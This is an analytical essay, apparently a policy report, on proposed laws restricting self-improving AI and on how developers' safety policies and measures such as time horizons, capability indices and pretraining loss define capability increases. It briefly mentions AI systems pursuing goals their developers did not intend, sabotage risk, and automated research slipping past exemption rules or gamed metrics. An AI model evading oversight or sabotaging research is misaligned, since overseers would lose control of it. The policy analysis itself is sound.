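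Khanna's plan to license the training and deployment of models could affect more people than the ban. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so a bank that fine-tunes an OpenAI model on its own loan documents might need a licence. Stan reports that the new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A bank that used another company's model would then avoid the requirement, but one that fine-tuned an OpenAI model might not.

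A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has established rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September 2026, but *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September.

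The ban depends on a model's level of ability, not on how much it has improved. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders's press release instead refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is a stricter standard than matching it. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. If it means an average person, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify.

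The Sanders-Casar definition includes the words "can easily be modified", so the gains that routine techniques could produce count against the developer. For example, human experts might average 80 points on a broad set of tests, while a model scores 60 but reaches 82 after an afternoon of fine-tuning. Under the illustrative clause, with fine-tuning on the exemption list, the 22-point gain would not count. Under the Sanders-Casar definition, the original model may already be illegal at 60 points, because anyone could easily raise it above the human level. An unchanged model could even become illegal if researchers elsewhere discovered an easier way to fine-tune it.

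Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the forced dissolution of a company. These penalties would apply to violations of both the pause and the ban. The summary doesn't define "advanced AI development", so an engineer who fine-tunes a model for a hospital cannot tell from it whether that work would be a crime. SB 27 has only civil penalties, although its fines could reach $1 million or more per violation per day. A vague exemption in a law with civil penalties mostly costs companies fines and legal fees, but if the penalty is prison, many people will stop doing work that the law was never meant to cover.

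| Proposal | Status | What it restricts | Treatment of routine techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27, California | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Share of compute used for frontier research; use of new models in that research | Counts them towards the cap; a change to the weights restarts the delay |
| SB 11, California | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Probably the development of self-improving AI, for a limited time | Not described in news reports |
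| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned as of 29 September 2026 | Self-improving models, and models that change their own controls, until an agency approves | No exemption reported; training would need a licence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 2026 | AI at or above human level; advanced AI development until rules exist | A model counts if someone could easily modify it to reach the banned level |

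### Reasons for exempting each technique

Supporters of exemptions can argue that routine techniques are everyday practice, that they mostly bring out abilities a model already has, that thousands of downstream developers use them, that they deliver safety fixes, and that regulators would struggle to police them. A downstream developer is a person or company that modifies a model someone else trained. These arguments are stronger for some techniques than for others.

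Hyperparameter search is arguably the most routine technique, because almost anyone who trains a model has to choose settings. A student who tries every combination of three values for four settings will train 81 models. If each one had to be compared with a baseline, the student would have to make 81 comparisons for one piece of coursework. A search might also produce a large improvement by correcting a badly chosen learning rate in the baseline model, and that gain would reflect an earlier mistake more than any real advance. An outsider who sees only the finished model usually can't tell how many settings its developer tried.

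Retrieval and in-context adaptation are even harder to regulate, because users do them by typing. When a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks about clause 12, the chatbot can answer a question it couldn't have answered a minute earlier. To police this, a regulator would have to inspect customers' prompts, a serious intrusion for very little benefit. The case for an exemption is weaker when a company builds a permanent library of documents and tools around a model, since a regulator could inspect that without reading anyone's conversations.

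The argument that routine techniques only bring out abilities a model already has applies most naturally to RLHF. If a user asks a base model for the capital of Peru, it may continue with more quiz questions, because questions often follow one another in its training text. After RLHF, it answers "Lima". Its score on a geography benchmark rises, although it had probably learned the fact in pretraining. A regulator who treated the higher score as a new ability would be mistaken about what the model knows. For most users, however, the ability is new in practice, because they couldn't get a reliable answer before. The argument is therefore strongest when testers have already brought out the baseline model's best performance, so that RLHF has little left to reveal.

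RLHF is also a common way to make a model safer. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives clear instructions for making a poison. Within days, it could train the model to refuse, but if that training also raised the model's benchmark scores, an approval rule might keep the safer version out of service while customers went on using the dangerous one. This is a good reason to exempt urgent safety fixes, but a weaker reason to exempt all RLHF, which can also train a model to comply with requests it used to refuse. SB 27 avoids the problem by letting a developer serve a changed model to customers immediately and delaying only its use in the developer's own research.

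The main reason to exempt fine-tuning is the number of developers who do it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, describes these developers as numerous, diverse and rapidly increasing, and warns that regulating them directly could be impractical and stifle innovation. If 5,000 companies each fine-tuned a model four times a year, and a regulator needed two working days to examine each result, the work would take 40,000 days a year. That would require about 180 full-time examiners, most of them reviewing routine products such as customer-service bots.

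Enforcement would also be uneven, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on private computers without telling anybody. Mostly law-abiding companies would apply for approval. This is much less of a problem at a large developer. Stan reports that Khanna's bill would place independent auditors inside every frontier lab, and Mowshowitz describes a similar role for embedded evaluators in AB 1, another California bill from 7 December. An evaluator with access to a company's training records could see a large fine-tuning run that outsiders could not.

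### Defining a modification by compute, data, technique or risk

An exemption list sorts modifications by technique. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung also consider sorting them by the compute or data used, or by the risk created, and each choice would exempt a different group of developers.

The main advantage of defining exemptions by technique is that developers can tell whether the rule applies before they start, without running any tests. But the names of techniques go out of date. Developers sometimes replace the human raters in RLHF with an AI system that judges the answers. The training works in much the same way, but a clause that exempts only *human* feedback wouldn't cover it. A broader term such as "preference training" would fix this, but it would also exempt more. It is also hard to infer purpose from technique, since a hospital and a group of criminals may fine-tune the same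 model in the same way.

Compute is also predictable, and unlike a list of techniques, it separates brief fine-tuning from long training runs. But it is a poor guide to danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take very little compute, because the model already has the knowledge needed to answer them.

A thousand carefully worked solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than a million customer emails, so a threshold based on the amount of data could miss the larger improvement. Data is easy to count in simple fine-tuning, where the developer has a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and it isn't obvious whether to count the problems, the attempts or the words in them. A data threshold would also encourage developers to use fewer and better examples, without making the resulting model any less capable.

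A definition based on risk comes closest to the law's purpose. It can distinguish a model fine-tuned to read X-rays from one fine-tuned to find flaws in banking software, even if both used the same amount of compute and data. But someone must assess the risk before anyone knows whether the rule applies, and a five-person start-up probably can't afford to do that, unlike a company that spends billions on research.

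A drafter could combine these tests, for example by exempting fine-tuning below a compute limit unless the developer trains the model for hacking or biological work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that regulators will need rules for the original developers in any case, such as restrictions on the modifications they allow. They think direct rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This approach puts most of the burden on a few large companies, whereas an exemption by technique covers those companies too.

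### The same techniques in automated research

Critics of exemption lists can point out that automated AI research consists largely of the techniques they exempt. An AI agent working on its successor might test 500 combinations of training settings, write programming problems with automatic checks, use them for reinforcement learning, and fine-tune the next model on the best solutions. It might also retrieve notes on earlier experiments to avoid repeating mistakes. If a bill paused recursive self-improvement but exempted hyperparameter search, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and retrieval, a developer could argue that every step was legal.

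Small gains can also accumulate quickly when AI does the research. If each round makes the next one 3 percent faster, 24 rounds will roughly double the speed. Any one round would look like routine tuning. The danger Becker describes comes from the repetition, so exempting techniques one at a time does not address it.

One response is to exempt a technique only when people carry it out. This distinction would have been clear a few years ago, but a hospital's engineers may now use a coding agent to set up an ordinary fine-tuning run. The hospital would lose the exemption if any help from AI removed it. But if a person only had to approve the work, a large developer could keep the exemption by having an engineer click "accept" at every step. A workable test would have to depend on who chooses the experiments and interprets the results, which is difficult to establish from outside a company.

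Limits based on the size of the developer avoid much of this. SB 27 applies only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, so it can count their hyperparameter searches without affecting students or hospitals. But Lifland and colleagues worry that start-ups, free of both the cap and the delay, could do AI research with the large developers' models, and that the results would get back to those developers. Even so, most of the reasons for exempting routine techniques are reasons to exempt small developers, and they give little support to exempting a frontier developer that uses the same techniques on thousands of chips to build its next model.

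## When do developers' own safety policies require new tests?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind first used numerical rules to decide when to retest a model, but both now judge whether a change matters. Neither exempts fine-tuning or other post-training. OpenAI ties its tests to development and deployment, and in September 2026 it also proposed new paperwork for training runs. All three companies' policies are voluntary, and each lists the dangerous capabilities the company looks for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

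### The sixfold and fourfold rules

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, to allow comparison between models from different dates. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

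The interval was meant to work together with a safety buffer. Google DeepMind planned to design its "early warning evaluations" to raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, short of a dangerous level. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the alarm should go off at any level from 10 units upwards. A model tested at 9 units raises no alarm, but the next test is due by 54 units, which is high enough to raise the alarm and still below the dangerous level. If the company tested only after every tenfold increase, the model could go from 9 units to 90, passing the dangerous level, before the next test.

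This only works if the developer can tell how far a model is from the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, but in one domain the company had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. In an October 2024 review, included in its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead, and it dropped the sixfold figure from the policy.

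Anthropic, however, kept a numerical interval. From October 2024, a model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines this as either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, including better prompting. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

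Small gains added up under this rule because the baseline was the last fully tested model, not the last release. Three successive 1.6-fold increases would amount to about a 4.1-fold increase and trigger the tests.

Anthropic's policy counted post-training only after it had accumulated, and measured it in calendar time because the company had no metric for how much these techniques improved a model. Two months of very successful reinforcement learning would not have reached the time limit. The trigger for a fourfold increase in effective compute might not have applied either, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining.

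The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and found that the extra time had improved the tests. It then doubled the limit to six months because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Some earlier tests had not prompted the model to reason step by step, so they may have underestimated what it could do. The longer limit was sensible at the time, but it becomes riskier as progress speeds up. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace of post-training, twice as much improvement could accumulate between tests.

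### Anthropic's switch to regular reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains neither trigger. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, with test results for each.

Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose main risks it has already publicly analysed. For internal models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that one could pose significantly greater risks, either from automated research or from pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold for "significantly".

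Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a routine update released the day after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. The update may still be tested, because Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and safety, with new releases.

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by saying that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high either. Longer studies, including a large laboratory trial, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. These problems are an argument against preset levels, and Anthropic doesn't mention the fourfold rule in its explanation,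 but a rule that sets when to test is also of little use if the test can't give a clear answer.

The consequences of a test also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, Anthropic publishes an analysis when a model is "significantly more capable". A vague trigger is more acceptable when it leads to a document than when it could halt the company's work.

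That February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Unlike the current policy, the promise has a baseline that anyone can identify, though whether a model "clearly" exceeds it is still a matter of judgement.

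### Google DeepMind's check after post-training

Google DeepMind's current policy comes closest to a rule on material capability enhancement. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, requires a full "critical capability assessment" before the first release of a new frontier model outside the company. A later version of the same model needs another assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

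Whether a new version needs new tests therefore depends on more than the size of the increase. A version that gained 15 points at translating poetry would probably not need a full assessment, but one that gained three points at hacking might, if the original model was already close to a dangerous level. The EU's Code of Practice uses much the same idea.

After a post-training run, Google DeepMind normally compares the resulting versions with the last one that had a full assessment. It looks at their origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and it may also run short forms of its tests for dangerous capabilities. A fine-tuned version still counts as the same model if its basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Such a version still goes through this comparison, but it doesn't automatically get the full assessment that a newly pretrained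 frontier model would.

General benchmarks could miss gains in a version fine-tuned only on virology, and the more specific tests are optional at this stage. Google DeepMind can also skip the full assessment for small, private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even with a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability.

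The framework's change history doesn't explain why the company dropped the sixfold and three-month rules. The framework still includes a buffer in the form of "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. The company may also test more often if progress speeds up. But the framework doesn't commit the company to publishing the checks it makes after post-training, so outsiders may never learn that it considered fully testing a new version and didn't.

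### OpenAI's reassessment of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for capability tests "before we deploy our models and during development". It combines tests that can keep up with frequent releases with periodic "deeper dives" to confirm that those tests still work. OpenAI said it did this because advances in reasoning had let it develop new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often. A trigger based only on training compute would miss many of those gains.

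OpenAI first concluded that a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. On 1 September 2026, after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model at the lower level, "High", needs safeguards against misuse before release, while one at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI attributed the new designation to better evidence, so a rule that required new tests only after a measured jump in capability might not have led to it.

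By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This is the clearest break with the usual exemptions, because many exemption lists would excuse the same training from scrutiny altogether. OpenAI described its guidelines as initial and was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with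 a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### Triggers based on the pace of progress

The companies still use numbers in their definitions of self-improvement, but these measure the speed of research rather than the gain from one version to the next. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a major cause. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold in a year.

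Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision dealt with a case that any law on self-improving AI could face, in which progress continues at its usual pace but would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, because the trend might simply continue. A legislature worried about human control might reasonably decide the opposite, since AI would still be doing much of the research.

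### Which triggers a regulator could use

| Policy | What leads to a new test or analysis | How post-training counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | By calendar time |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, six months of improvements, or the officer's decision | Once six months have accumulated |
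| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A report every three to six months; sooner for a "significantly more capable" model | If the resulting model meets that description |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | First outside release; later versions if an increase undermines the case for accepting the risk | A finished run normally leads to a check |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework and 2026 guidelines | Development and deployment | The guidelines call for documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues |

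The most practical triggers for a regulator are dated events, such as a first release, the end of a post-training run or the passing of six months, because an inspector could check them against a company's records without measuring anything. Anthropic's version history records one late round of tests under the three-month limit and none under the six-month limit. This is weak evidence, because the history contains no later review like the one from 2024.

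The multiples of effective compute are much harder to recommend, because a regulator would need the company's own data to calculate them and both companies that used them have dropped them. But Anthropic's old baseline, the last *fully tested* model, is worth keeping, and Google DeepMind still uses it. A regulator could combine that baseline with a quick check after every large post-training run and a full assessment at least every six months, even if the changes seemed small.

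The hardest part of these policies to copy into law is their reliance on the developer's own judgement. Anthropic decides what is "significantly more capable", Google DeepMind decides whether an increase undermines its own case for accepting a risk, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". A company can reasonably write "we determine" in a voluntary policy, but a law with the same wording would let the company decide whether the law applied to it.

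Regulators may also be unable to enforce the triggers that already exist. California can fine large developers for breaking the frameworks they publish under SB 53, but Anthropic handles such legal requirements in documents separate from its voluntary safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU's Code of Practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A company could therefore promise more frequent tests in its voluntary policy than in the document the state can enforce.

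## How can an increase in capability be measured?

How large an improvement looks depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose one model's benchmark score rises from 80 to 90 percent and another's from 50 to 60. Both gain ten points, but the first model's errors fall by half and the second's by only a fifth. Anyone writing a threshold has to decide whether the law should treat these two cases alike.

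### Points and the share of the gap closed

The simplest measure subtracts the old score from the new one. Both models in the example would meet a ten-point threshold. A clause that uses this measure should specify "percentage points", because "10 percent" could be read as 10 percent of the old score. Under that reading, a rise from 80 to 88 percent would be enough, as would a rise from 50 to 55.

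Points ignore how much room a model has left to improve. The share of the gap closed divides the gain by the distance between the old score and the best possible one:

(new − old) / (best − old)

If the best possible score is 100, a rise from 80 to 90 closes half of the gap to that score (10/20), and a rise from 50 to 60 closes a fifth (10/50). These fractions are also the share of errors removed. But if a few questions have wrong answer keys and nobody can score above 95, the rise from 80 to 90 closes two-thirds of the gap (10/15). A clause therefore has to state the best possible score as well as the threshold.

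*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) applies this formula in a new benchmark from the company Scale AI, which tests how well AI agents do the research involved in building AI models. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a working baseline and a limited amount of time and computing power to improve on it, and a hidden test then scores the result. On one task the baseline solves 11 percent of the problems, so an agent that reaches 74 percent has closed 63/89, or 71 percent, of the gap. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 13 models tested, closed an average of 29.7 percent of the gap across all 45 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, closed 24.9 percent.

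RSI Bench compares an agent's work with the baseline it started from and doesn't directly compare models. A regulator measuring how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor would still have to choose a unit. The improvement could be reported as 4.8 points, or as about 6 percent of the distance between the older model's score and 100. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that 100 isn't always achievable. On some tasks it means zero loss, or perfect prediction, which no model of real text could reach. This may partly explain why no model averaged more than 6.2 percent on the pretraining tasks, although Yi and Gosai also describe agents that stopped early or tested the wrong ideas.

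A legal threshold based on the share of the gap closed becomes very sensitive near the top of the scale. A quarter of the gap is five points for a model at 80 but only one point for a model at 96, where luck on a few questions could decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The percentages from successive releases also can't be added together. Two releases that each close 20 percent of the remaining gap take a model from 80 to 84 and then to 87.2. Together they close 36 percent of the original gap, though neither would cross a 25 percent threshold alone.

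### Log-odds and capability indices

Statisticians often compare success rates by their odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 4 to 1 at 80 percent and 9 to 1 at 90 percent. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate, and the increase is the difference in log-odds. From 80 to 90 percent, it is ln 9 − ln 4, or about 0.81.

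| Measure | 80% to 90% | 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 | 10 |
| Increase relative to the old score | 12.5% | 20% |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 20% |
| Share of the gap closed, if the best score is 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.81 | 0.41 |

A log-odds threshold of 0.5 would require a model scoring 50 percent to reach about 62, a model scoring 80 to reach 87, and a model scoring 95 to reach 97. Few legislators would find log-odds intuitive, but they could list the required scores in a schedule to the law.

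Log-odds matter more as the basis of capability indices, which put many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so nobody has to run every test on every model. In a standard form of the theory, a model with ability C has the following expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

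expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The log-odds of the expected score are a(C − D), where a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 80 to 90 percent corresponds to about eight points of ability, and a rise from 50 to 60 percent to about four. A computer estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together from the whole table of results, so one unusual score has little effect on a model's estimated ability.

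Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using data from September 2026, it fitted straight lines to the scores of models that had the highest score when they were released. The highest score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. A five-point increase would therefore take a little over four months at the newer pace and ten months at the older one. If a legislature had set a five-point threshold in 2023, its regulator would have had much more work than the legislature expected.

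The scores of old models can also change. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI data set and 153.06 in the September 2026 data. The 0.93-point drop is small, but it's about as large as some of the differences between releases, so a clause that used the index would have to specify a dated edition.

Google DeepMind keeps an internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that the index had risen steadily, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Such an index can show a departure from the company's own trend, but a regulator could not convert its points into Epoch's without knowing which tests it contains and how the company weights them.

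### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's capability in hours, based on the length of the tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success, according to a curve fitted to its results. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes.

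*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the original method. METR assembled 170 tasks, timed people who completed them, and recorded how often AI agents succeeded. It then fitted a curve for each agent. If t is the length of the task and h is the horizon, the curve amounts to:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

The exponent b determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, with odds of 4 to 1, then has a horizon of four hours, and a model that succeeds on 90 percent has a horizon of nine. A rise from 50 to 60 percent would extend the horizon only from one hour to an hour and a half. If the law required approval whenever a new model's horizon was at least double the baseline's, only the rise from 80 to 90 percent would require approval.

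The time horizon of frontier AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a person would take, now doubles several times a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four in 2024. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

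A doubling may be close to the smallest increase that the time-horizon method can reliably detect. METR (2026) put its error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and somewhat less when comparing two models. In an extreme case reported by Understanding AI, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

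A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

Even in software, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passed the tests in one popular benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, benchmark horizons overstate the increase in capability as well as its level.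 If the ratios instead stayed constant, a rule about increases could ignore them, because a doubling on the benchmark would still mean a doubling at work.

### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts the size of a training run for improvements in method:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If new methods reach the same loss with half as many operations, the efficiency gain is 2, and a run of 3 × 10^26 operations counts as 6 × 10^26. To estimate the gain, a developer can train a series of small models with the old methods and the new ones, compare the compute each set of methods needs for the same result, and assume that the ratio holds for a much larger model. That assumption is hard to check because the developer would have to repeat its largest training run with the old methods.

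A threshold in these units is a multiple, such as the fourfold increase that Anthropic used until February 2026. A developer could reach it with four times the computing power, with methods four times as efficient, or by doubling both. A limit on raw compute would count only the extra computing power. It would miss gains in efficiency, which a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

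Converting a multiple of effective compute into a change in test scores requires another estimate, of how much scores rise with compute on a given benchmark. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A rise from 80 to 90 percent then corresponds to about 6.5 times as much effective compute, and a rise from 50 to 60 percent to about 2.5 times, so only the first would exceed a fourfold threshold. On another benchmark, the same increase in compute might add half as much to the log-odds, or almost nothing. A rule based on effective compute therefore restricts the developer's investment in general ability but does not measure what the model can now do.

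### Pretraining loss

Loss measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

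A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values are better for both measures. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a measure that all developers could share, and argues that surprising new capabilities mostly come from progress in prediction. The post calls for "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. These limits would apply to a model's level of capability, but a legislature could also use loss to regulate increases, for example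 by requiring new tests each time loss falls by 0.05.

OpenAI started the process by publishing its own figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, using 13 OpenAI models measured on the same unseen code from the company's own software. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. A fall of 0.05, which would have taken more than two years at the old pace, now takes about four months.

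The cause of the break is disputed. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the seven-fold figure partly reflects a slow period before the break, and extending the new trend line into 2027 would be unwise. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, because recent models train on more code and OpenAI measures loss on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the choice between code and other text made little difference to how loss related to ability in models with downloadable weights. This weakens Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI.

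The biggest drawback of loss is that it leaves out post-training. Kaplan (2026) raises this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a rule based only on loss would have ranked them in the wrong order. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o, which had about the same loss but scored 127, and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning. If our example model went from 80 to 90 percent through post-training alone, its pretraining loss would not change.

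Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress in capability does not show up in loss. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The frontier for such models rose by 13.3 points a year, so the rate at fixed loss was about 52 percent of the overall rate, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the result also held for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if a cap led developers to work harder on post-training.

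Loss is harder to compare between models from different companies than between models from the same company. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a regulator would need a common text that none of the models had seen in training.

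A developer might also raise a model's measured loss to stay outside a limit. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Subtler manipulation might be difficult to prove.

### Disagreement between the measures

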